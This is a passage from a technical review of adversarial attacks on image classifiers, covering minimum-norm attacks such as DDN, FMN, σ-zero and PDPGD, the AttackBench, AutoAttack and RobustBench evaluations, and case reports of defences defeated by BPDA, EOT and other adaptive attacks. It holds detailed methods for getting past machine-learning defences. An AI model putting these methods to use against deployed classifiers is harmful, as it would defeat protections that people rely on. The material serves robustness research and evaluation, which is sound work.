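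The search over c makes the attack slow. Nine rounds of 10,000 steps can take 90,000 gradients for one image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 54,007 for MNIST, even with early stopping, and more than 35 hours on one graphics card for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Fixing c would not solve this, because the best value for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Carlini and Wagner accept that their attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but point out that a few minutes per image would not stop a real attacker. Slowness matters more to someone who has to test thousands of images or generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

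### DDN: separating direction from length

Rony's group removed the constant altogether. In their attack, called decoupled direction and norm (DDN), the gradient decides only the direction of the perturbation. Its length follows a simple rule that depends on whether the model currently errs. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and scale it to length 1.
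2. Add α times this vector to δ.
3. Multiply the radius ε by 1 − γ if the current image is misclassified, and by 1 + γ if it is not.
4. Rescale δ to length ε, and clip the pixels to their range.

The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation it has found. Suppose the attack reaches a radius of 0.05 on the example network, in the best direction, with γ = 0.05. The network errs there, so the radius shrinks by 5% at a time until it reaches 0.0387, where the network's answer is correct. The radius then rises to 0.0406, where the network errs, falls to 0.0386 and rises to 0.0405. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful radii fall slowly towards the true distance of 0.04. On a curved boundary, the gradient steps also turn δ towards directions in which a shorter perturbation causes an error.

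Scaling the gradient to length 1 also removes most of the trouble with cross-entropy, whose gradient can grow by several orders of magnitude during a search.

Rony and colleagues chose γ = 0.05 for runs of 100 steps because 100 successive reductions take the radius from 1 to about 0.006. That is close to the smallest possible change in an image rounded to 256 levels, which is one grey level in one pixel. The step size α falls gradually from 1 to 0.01. They report that 100 steps on MNIST gave perturbations with an average length within 5% of that from the Carlini and Wagner attack, which used 54,007 gradients. On ImageNet, 100 steps took less than ten minutes for 1,000 images and gave a lower average length than the Carlini and Wagner attack, though their attack failed on 0.4% of the images.

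### FMN: the same idea for other norms

DDN is specific to ℓ2 and rescales every perturbation to exactly the current radius, ε. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) explain that this rescaling hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) instead treats ε as an upper limit and projects a perturbation only if it is longer.

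FMN alternates between updating the radius and updating the perturbation. The rule for the radius has three cases:

- If the attack has not yet found an error, the new radius is the current size of δ plus the estimated distance to the boundary. The estimate is DeepFool's: the margin divided by the gradient's size in the dual norm.
- If it has found an error before but the current image is classified correctly, the radius grows by a small fraction γ.
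- If the current image is misclassified, the radius shrinks by the fraction γ, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

For the example network under ℓ∞, the first estimate is 0.2/7 = 0.0286, which is the exact distance. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess an initial radius, as they would with DDN. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later paper on tuning the attack's settings, describes a version that starts with an infinite radius so that the search is unconstrained at first.

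FMN uses the margin as its loss rather than cross-entropy. To update δ, it takes a step that lowers the margin, then projects the result onto the set allowed by the current radius, as PGD does. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε entries with the largest changes and sets the rest to zero. Both γ and the step size shrink during the run, which reduces the oscillation across the boundary.

Pintor and colleagues report that FMN rarely needs more than 100 steps to come within 10% of its final result. They found its largest advantage over earlier attacks under ℓ1. They say it performs only about as well as the others under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, particularly on networks trained to be robust, where noisy gradients and flat regions around the image can slow its first steps.

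Other attacks can also use the rule for the radius. Scionis and colleagues combined it with APGD in 2026. Their version keeps APGD's checkpoints for halving the step size, but shrinks the radius after a success and grows it otherwise. It also scales the step size in proportion to the radius.

### σ-zero: a smooth count of changed values

FMN's treatment of ℓ0 is crude because the gradient step takes no account of how many values it changes, and the projection then discards most of them. The count can't guide a gradient search directly, since it stays the same when a changed value changes a little more. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced it with a smooth approximation:

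‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a value changed by much more than √σ. They set σ = 0.001, so four pixels changed by 0.1 count as 3.64 instead of 4, and one pixel changed by 0.4 counts as 0.994 instead of 1. The approximation is useful because each term's slope is about 16.5 at a change of 0.01 but only 0.03 at a change of 0.4, so minimising the sum pushes small changes towards zero and has little effect on large ones.

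The attack minimises the clipped margin, max(margin, 0), plus this sum divided by the number of input values. While the model classifies the input correctly, both terms contribute to the gradient. Once the model misclassifies it, the margin term is zero, and the search only reduces the number of changes until the classification becomes correct again. Cinà and colleagues therefore need no constant c to balance the terms.

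The smooth count alone tends to leave tiny changes in every input value, so after each step the attack sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly whenever the current image is misclassified and falls slightly when it isn't. Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time and found that thresholding greatly reduced the number of changed values.

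They report smaller perturbations than every other minimum-norm attack in their tests, with the same settings throughout. On their most robust CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation changed 32 of the 3,072 values, compared with 52 for FMN. These figures count the three colour values of a pixel separately, whereas Carlini and Wagner normally count whole pixels, so the results are not directly comparable.

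### PDPGD: adjusting the penalty during the search

Matyasko and Chau kept the penalty but removed the repeated runs. Their attack, primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), updates the perturbation and the penalty weight λ together in one run. The starting point is the Lagrangian, a standard way to combine an objective with a constraint:

‖δ‖ + λ × (penalty for a correct classification)

The search can be described as a game between two players, one choosing δ to make this expression small and the other choosing λ to make it large. While the model is still right, the second player gains by raising λ, which makes causing an error more important to the first. Once the model makes an error, the second player no longer has a reason to keep λ high, so the size of δ matters more. The weight λ therefore changes during the search, whereas a binary search over c has to complete an optimisation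 before each change of weight.

The yes-or-no penalty has no useful gradient with respect to δ, so it is replaced with ln(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. This function is smooth everywhere, unlike the clipped margin, which has a kink.

The ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms are not smooth, so the attack uses a proximal step for them. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss, then applies a formula that reduces the norm directly. For ℓ1, the formula moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.02, changes of 0.05, −0.01 and 0.03 become 0.03, 0 and 0.01. This produces exact zeros, which gradient steps alone almost never do. For colour images, Matyasko and Chau also give an ℓ0 version that treats the three values of a pixel as a group, so that it minimises the number of changed pixels.

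In their 2026 pool of minimum-norm attacks, Scionis and colleagues still include PDPGD, FMN, DDN and σ-zero, but not L-BFGS, DeepFool or the Carlini and Wagner attack. For ℓ0, they replaced PDPGD's usual proximal formula with one that leaves fewer values changed.

The table compares the seven methods.

| Attack | Objective | How it handles the constraints | Cost per step | Suitable norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
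| L-BFGS | Norm plus cross-entropy | Penalty with a line search over c; the optimiser keeps pixels in range | At least one forward and one backward pass; a new run for each c | ℓ2 |
| DeepFool | Distance to the linearised boundary | Steps to the boundary, then overshoots by 2%; no pixel limits | One forward pass and one backward pass per class | ℓ2, ℓ1, ℓ∞ |
| Carlini and Wagner | Squared norm plus logit difference | Penalty with a binary search over c; tanh keeps pixels in range | One forward and one backward pass; a new run for each c | ℓ2; separate versions for ℓ0 and ℓ∞ |
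| DDN | Cross-entropy at the current radius | Radius shrinks after an error and grows otherwise; clips pixels | One forward and one backward pass | ℓ2 |
| FMN | Margin within the current radius | Adaptive radius with projection; clips pixels | One forward and one backward pass, plus a projection | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| σ-zero | Clipped margin plus a smooth count of changes | No constant to tune; sets small changes to zero; clips pixels | One forward and one backward pass | ℓ0 |
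| PDPGD | Norm plus a logistic loss on the margin | Updates the penalty weight during the run; clips pixels | One forward and one backward pass, plus a proximal step | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |

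## Controlled comparisons of the search methods

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but their results can't be combined into a ranking. Each paper tests its attack on its own selection of networks. Some report the success rate at a single perturbation budget, such as 8/255, and others the median perturbation size, and neither figure can be converted into the other. Researchers also reimplement rival attacks, sometimes with mistakes.

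Attacks also differ in how much computation they use, and giving each the same number of steps doesn't make a comparison fair. A step usually takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, but some attacks restart several times or tune a setting while running, which adds many passes. Cinà and colleagues built their benchmark, AttackBench, to remove these differences.

### The same limit for every attack

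AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. Cinà's group left nearly all of them at their default settings and added a counter to the network that stops an attack after 2,000 forward and backward passes in total on an image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. The smallest successful perturbation found by then is kept. The limit also has to cover the search over ε for fixed-budget attacks and the search over c for the Carlini and Wagner attack.

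The group ran all 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. That makes 650 combinations, although the paper reports 815. One network for each dataset had no defence.

To score an attack, the benchmark first takes the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. These minima stand in for the unknown true distances. It then compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, where a smaller area means a stronger attack:

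score = (B − A) / (B − A*)

Here A is the area for the attack and A* is the area for all the attacks combined. B is the area that would result if no attack succeeded, up to the budget at which the combined attacks break every image. A score of 100% means that no other attack found a smaller perturbation for any image.

Suppose the smallest known distances for five images are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, and one attack finds 0, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07. The area under each curve equals the average distance, so A* is 0.028 and A is 0.032. The model classifies 80% of the unaltered images correctly, so B is 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056. The attack therefore scores (0.056 − 0.032)/(0.056 − 0.028) = 0.024/0.028, or 86%.

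The score depends heavily on the most robust image. If the last distance were 0.7 instead of 0.07 for both, the same attack would score 99%, although its perturbation for the second image would still be twice as large as necessary. Two high scores can therefore differ by only a few points even when the perturbations differ more in size.

The table gives the highest scores on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five networks. For the one-step gradient attack, it gives the lowest score among implementations with similar results.

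| Norm | First | Second | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | not tested |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | 28.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | 37.9 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | 62.9 |

ℓ0 is the only norm with a clear winner. Under ℓ2, the top five attacks score within about two points of one another. An attack that does well under one norm can do badly under another, as PDPGD did when it came first under ℓ1 but scored only 39.3 under ℓ0. On ImageNet, σ-zero, DDN and targeted APGD again came first under their respective norms, while APGD beat PDPGD under ℓ1 by 98.0 to 97.3 but took three times as long.

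Several members of Cinà's group also helped to design σ-zero, FMN or DDN. The default settings of these methods may suit the benchmark's limit particularly well. DDN only tied with APGD, however, and σ-zero's 13-point lead is so large that the settings are unlikely to explain it.

DeepFool's ranking against the single sign step changed with the conditions of the comparison. DeepFool easily beat the sign step in the paper that introduced it, where the sign step used the same ε for every image. AttackBench searches for the smallest ε at which the sign step fools the network on each image. Under ℓ∞, one implementation of DeepFool scored 46.8 in AttackBench, well below the sign step's 62.9. The two comparisons also used different networks and software, so the search may not explain the whole reversal.

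Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step size. The best attack under each of the four norms also adjusts its step size during the run, usually by shrinking it. Few of the leading attacks use momentum or optimisers such as Adam. Cinà's group did not switch these features off one at a time, so the benchmark doesn't show how much each contributes. A fixed step size may do little harm under ℓ∞, where the basic iterative method, which uses one, scored 94.6.

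### One attack in different software

APGD for the ℓ1 norm scored 90.9 on CIFAR-10 in its original code but only 25.6 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starting points at each budget, which is five in the library and one in the original code. The library therefore uses up its passes on the first few budgets and never reaches the smaller ones. Extra starts can help when an evaluator tests a single budget without a limit on passes, so the low score comes from a default that doesn't suit this test, not from a faulty algorithm.

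On ImageNet, the original code did badly, scoring 36.2 under ℓ2 and 39.1 under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9 and 97.0 for the version in the AdvLib library. Cinà's group note that the original code used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the difference-of-logits ratio. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because the original code was among the best on CIFAR-10, and Croce and Hein had found that the loss made little difference to ℓ2 attacks on that dataset.

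Some versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack also waste computation by calculating the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one. The group also found programming errors that stop attacks from running. In the Foolbox library, for example, FMN could crash under ℓ0 during the projection step. A researcher who compares a new attack with a weak version of an old one may therefore report an improvement that doesn't exist.

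### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

No attack in AttackBench scored 100, so an evaluator can get a stronger test by running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the guide to their widely used software, set out a standard combination of four:

- APGD with cross-entropy, run once.
- Targeted APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, run on nine wrong classes.
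- The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, also run on nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries up to 5,000 random changes.

Each gradient run has 100 steps. The user chooses the norm and ε, and everything else stays fixed, so a defender can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. One version uses more compute to add restarts. Another, for models with random components, averages gradients over 20 evaluations.

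In 2020, Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. The drop was more than 10% for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test in 2020. The ranking excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop to reach an answer. These features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

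In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 models for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, nearly all at a budget of 8/255. The best had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. Its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. The network that Mądry's group published in 2018 had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the best model from 2020 had 65.87%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top model had a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

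The top-ranked model on CIFAR-10 was from 2024, and neither list had a newer entry. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

The ranking also records when another attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did. For 83 of the 99 CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack's figure was still the lowest known, and for another 12 the difference was less than half a percentage point. The other four show how far the standard test can be off:

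| Type of model | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger version | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller version | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The larger MeanSparse model would have ranked first by AutoAttack's figure. The lower figures came from attacks that researchers had adapted to the defence or run with more restarts. The agreement on the 83 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them may never have been tested with a stronger attack.

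### Choosing how many passes to spend

AutoAttack tests one ε at a time and gives users little control over how much computation it uses. It stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds, so a weak model takes far fewer passes than a robust one. Scionis and colleagues measured between 192 and 6,691 passes per image under ℓ∞, depending on the model. In July 2026, they proposed building a set of attacks to fit a chosen number of passes.

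They began with seven minimum-norm attacks, including σ-zero, DDN, FMN and their own version of APGD, and added restarts and targeted runs. A greedy procedure then allocated the passes in stages, each time giving more to whichever attack would most increase the AttackBench score per extra pass, until it had allocated 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image.

Scionis's group chose the sets using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. Average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the sets were not specific to the models used to choose them. The table compares the 12,000-pass sets with AutoAttack on the 13 test models.

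| Norm | Models where the set's score is at least as high | Models where it finds equal or lower robust accuracy at the standard ε | Average robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

At the standard ε under ℓ∞, the most common setting, AutoAttack was thus slightly stronger than the new sets and used at most a little over half as many passes. The new sets are better for measuring the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, because they produce it in one run, whereas AutoAttack must start again for each ε. Scionis's group estimated AutoAttack's curve from results at ten values of ε, joined by straight lines, so very small differences in the scores shouldn't be given much weight.

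A short run can also be enough to reject a model. More searching can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, searching for longer on the new model can't close the gap.

### How the ranking of models depends on ε

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places across these budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places. Some of these moves may matter little, because the models' robust accuracies are close together at very small and very large budgets. Under ℓ∞, the group saw only one pair of models change order at a budget above the standard one.

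Changing the norm has a larger effect and can reverse which of two networks is more robust. One network trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranked first under that norm, with a robust accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255, but its robust accuracy was only 7.8% under ℓ1 with a budget of 12. Another network, trained against ℓ1 attacks, reached 51.7% in the same ℓ1 test but only 35.7% under ℓ∞.

Scionis's group propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve, so that evaluators don't need to choose an ε, though they must still choose a norm. Because the area is an average, it can be the same for a model that resists small perturbations well and one that holds up better against large ones. The group advise evaluators to look at the part of the curve that matters for their application.

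### The distance to the true optimum

Both benchmarks measure attacks against the best result from their own pool. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial example, the score doesn't reflect the miss. σ-zero's score of 98.4 therefore means it came close to the best known perturbations, which may be larger than necessary. Both pools contain only gradient attacks, so a defence that makes gradients misleading could defeat all of them.

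For some models, formal verification limits how much an attack can overestimate robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network with a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a provable lower bound of 32.24%. A perfect attack could therefore lower AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. But this network's developers trained it to be easy to verify, and it correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images. RobustBench gives no provable lower bound for the large networks at the top of its ranking.

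The results also cover only image classifiers. AttackBench's ranking may not hold for malware detectors, for example, where the attacker faces different constraints.

### Ranking models without attacks

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, estimate robustness without running attacks. Their method computes the input gradient once for each image, marks where it changes sharply from one pixel to the next, and compares this map with the edges in the image. They expect a closer match to indicate a more robust model, on the idea that robust models are sensitive to visible shapes and fragile ones to scattered pixels. The evaluator needs no norm, ε or labels, and can use any ten public photographs.

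Wang's group tested the method on 38 models, including some that answer questions about images. On average, it put 83.7% of model pairs in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack did, compared with 50% for guessing. When they shuffled the positions of the gradient's values, agreement fell to 62.1%, so the gradient's match with the image's shapes carries information.

Agreement was about 96% for classifiers under ℓ2 attacks but 70% to 76% for large vision-language models. There were only five vision-language models, so one pair in the wrong order changes their agreement by ten percentage points.

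The new method ranked 14 classifiers in 18.2 seconds, whereas AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on a single classifier. Part of this difference is because AutoAttack processed 1,000 images and the new method processed only ten per classifier.

On average, the new method orders about one pair of classifiers in six differently from PGD. Among the 14 classifiers, PGD and AutoAttack ordered only 3 of 91 pairs differently, although the two tests used different budgets. Wang and colleagues reply that no attack gives the true ranking either, so some of the differences may reveal a weakness in the attacks. That is possible, but a low score from the new method, unlike a successful attack, doesn't provide a misclassified image to check, and a high score doesn't guarantee that none exists. Wang and colleagues recommend the method for screening before a full test with attacks.

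## Case reports of defences that misled the gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a model does well against gradient attacks because its gradients misdirect the search, although adversarial examples exist nearby. Some developers build it in on purpose, but many cause it by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) sorted the causes into types and gave a way to attack models affected by each. Their techniques are now standard parts of adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

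### Operations without a useful derivative

Many defences pass the image through a preprocessor g before the classifier f sees it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole model is:

∇x f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ ∇f(g(x))

J(x) is the matrix of g's derivatives, and the last factor is the classifier's gradient at the processed image. If g rounds pixel values, J(x) is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product.

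The attacker can get around this because a preprocessor has to leave ordinary images recognisable, so g(x) is usually close to x. The identity function therefore approximates g reasonably well, and its derivative matrix is the identity matrix. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real g on the forward pass and replaces it with the identity function on the backward pass, so the attacker uses ∇f evaluated at g(x) as the approximate gradient with respect to x.

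Suppose a defender rounds both inputs of the small example network to one decimal place. At (0.6, 0.4) the margin is 0.2, and rounding makes its true gradient zero. BPDA still gives (3, −4), so the attacker lowers the first input and raises the second. With steps of 0.02, the margin stays at 0.2 at (0.58, 0.42) and (0.56, 0.44), because both round back to (0.6, 0.4). The third step reaches (0.54, 0.46), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5), and the margin drops to −0.5.

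The stand-in can be any differentiable function close to the real operation, not only the identity. It should replace the operation only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack that uses the exact gradient, because its gradients are approximate.

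The choice of substitute derivative matters most when the operation is far from the identity. Spiking neural networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses, need a substitute derivative for training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that an attack using the same substitute can fail and make the network look safe, so it tries several substitutes on each image.

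### Randomness

Other defences crop, resize or add noise to the image at random each time. A gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. The attacker therefore raises the average loss over the random choice r, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

∇x E[L(f_r(x), y)] = E[∇x L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ_k ∇x L(f_{r_k}(x), y)

An average is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The first equality therefore holds as long as the probabilities of the random choices don't depend on x. The attacker estimates the right-hand side by running the model n times and averaging the gradients.

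Averaging n independent gradients divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 1 on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 3. A single gradient has the wrong sign at that pixel about 37% of the time, compared with about 15% for an average of ten gradients and about 0.04% for an average of 100.

Averaging doesn't remove a consistent error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that shifts the model's outputs in a fixed way to mislead black-box attackers who estimate gradients from scores. The defence held up against EOT and one other adaptive attack, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove the fixed shift was the reason.

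### Numerical saturation

When very large logits make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero, the attacker can switch to a loss that doesn't saturate, such as the logit difference, or scale the logits down.

Long computations can also make a gradient vanish or explode, for example when a defence runs an optimisation loop on every image. Athalye's group suggest searching over a new variable z that maps only to images the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker then doesn't need to differentiate through the loop.

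### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation shows how completely saturation can hide a model's weakness. Its developers trained a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature. They used that network's probabilities as labels to train a second network with the same architecture, also at temperature T, and then ran the second network with T set to 1. To give confident answers during training, the second network has to offset the division, so it learns logits about T times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

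In the developers' tests on MNIST, an earlier attack succeeded 91% of the time at temperature T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logit difference, succeeded on every image at T = 100, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the size of the perturbations it needed was almost uncorrelated with the temperature.

Carlini and Wagner also checked that saturation was the cause. L-BFGS failed against distilled networks with cross-entropy but worked with their loss. If saturation was the cause, dividing the logits by T should also have made the single sign step work, but it didn't, and they could not explain why.

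Distillation may have been of some use. With random target classes on CIFAR-10, the average perturbation length was 0.60 for distilled networks and 0.33 for ordinary ones. Both are small, but Carlini and Wagner's phrase "marginal value" seems a little harsh for that dataset.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye's group examined nine defences published at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The group's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets set in the original papers. The table lists four of the seven.

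| Defence | What it does to the image | Remedy | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes its size and position at random | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
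| PixelDefend | moves it towards images that a generative model finds likely | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT needs only a sample of the choices at each step.

The first of the other three defences, stochastic activation pruning, switches off units at random. Its developers had tested it only with single-step attacks, and an attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0%. The second, a detector based on distances between neighbouring inputs, missed high-confidence adversarial examples, even though Athalye's group had made them without taking the detector into account. The third, Defense-GAN, replaces the image with a similar one from a generative network. It partly withstood the attack, keeping 55% of its accuracy on MNIST.

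Masking can also weaken a defence that works. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the same review. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training reached 80% accuracy in its developers' tests but only 30% under BPDA. The developers had trained the model on examples from a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a stronger one.

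### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all defence papers included some adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with known techniques. The table shows five results on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

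| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy on re-examination | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | averaged gradients over 20,000 nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | removed two numerically unstable operations |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | under 0.5% | used the distances by which the model classifies |
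| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | took larger steps and more of them, then added a different attack |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | differentiated through the random mixing at every step |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs survive, so the loss is a series of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. A gradient describes only the plateau on which the image lies. The model isn't random, but averaging the gradient over many nearby points still reveals the overall slope. This took 20,000 points at each of 100 steps, or about two million gradients per image, far more than a standard test uses.

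The ensemble diversity defence apparently didn't mask gradients. Its developers had tested it with a gradient attack that took ten small steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Restarts lowered it to 7%, and an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary succeeded on the remaining images.

EOT has to take its average at the right point in the attack, as the mixup case shows. The mixup defence blends the image with randomly chosen others and averages the model's predictions. Its developers had run several attacks separately and averaged the finished perturbations, but an average of failed attacks is unlikely to succeed. Tramèr's group instead averaged over the blends at each step of the attack. The underlying adversarially trained model had 42.5% accuracy without the defence, so mixup had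 added at most about one percentage point.

Improving the gradient does not help if the attack loss is wrong for the defence. The detector "The Odds are Odd" adds noise to an image and flags it as adversarial if the logits shift in an unusual way. It can catch both PGD images, which produce abnormally confident errors, and images from minimum-norm attacks, which lie so close to the boundary that noise changes the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues searched for images whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and used EOT on that objective. Their attack reduced the detection rate from the 71.4% reported by the developers to 0%.

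Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

### Sabre and the misuse of BPDA

Sabre, a preprocessing defence, appeared at a top security conference in 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) broke four successive versions of Sabre's code, changing about one line each time.

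The first version's preprocessor was already differentiable, but the developers' evaluation wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Without the wrapper, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at 8/255. The developers then added a smooth version of rounding, but its slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. With BPDA, which was needed here, the attack succeeded on every image when the defence rounded pixels to one decimal place.

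The next release used ordinary rounding, which makes the gradient zero, and appeared to have 90% accuracy. Carlini left out the rounding during the search and restored it for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%. On the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. When Carlini reversed the direction of PGD's steps, accuracy fell to 4%.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and an attack with its own bug

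*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a more promising defence. The defence feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from many of its layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer or class. Targeted attacks on the model changed images in ways that people could recognise, such as by adding features of the target class. Attacks on robust models often do this, so it seemed to be evidence that the gradients were sound.

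Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its developers' code and attacked 100 images from each dataset at 8/255. Their PGD attack became stronger in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
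| Search on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax during the search caused the largest single-stage drop on CIFAR-10, even though the attack still had to succeed against the full defence. CrossMax had therefore been making adversarial examples harder to find.

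The first version of this re-evaluation, from November 2024, was wrong, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so perturbations could reach 160/255. Zhang's group acknowledged the mistake, and the figures above come from their corrected version. They now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

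Fort, who helped develop the defence, measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the model. This is consistent with the corrected 13.8%, because the models differ, and is still far below the 48% from the original tests.

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count, because they change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience classified an altered image of a house as a road, as the model had. This is weak evidence, since the audience saw only two such images and chose from a short list of classes. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own perturbations were recognisable and others were not.

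### Purifiers that need expensive attacks

Diffusion purifiers add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation too. They combine randomness with a long computation, so a full attack takes a lot of memory and time. DiffPure, a well-known example, had 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original tests and 51.13% in a later evaluation. *ADBM* (2024) reduced this to 45.83% on 512 images by computing the exact gradient and averaging over more random runs. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used a similar attack and also found lower accuracy than the developers had.

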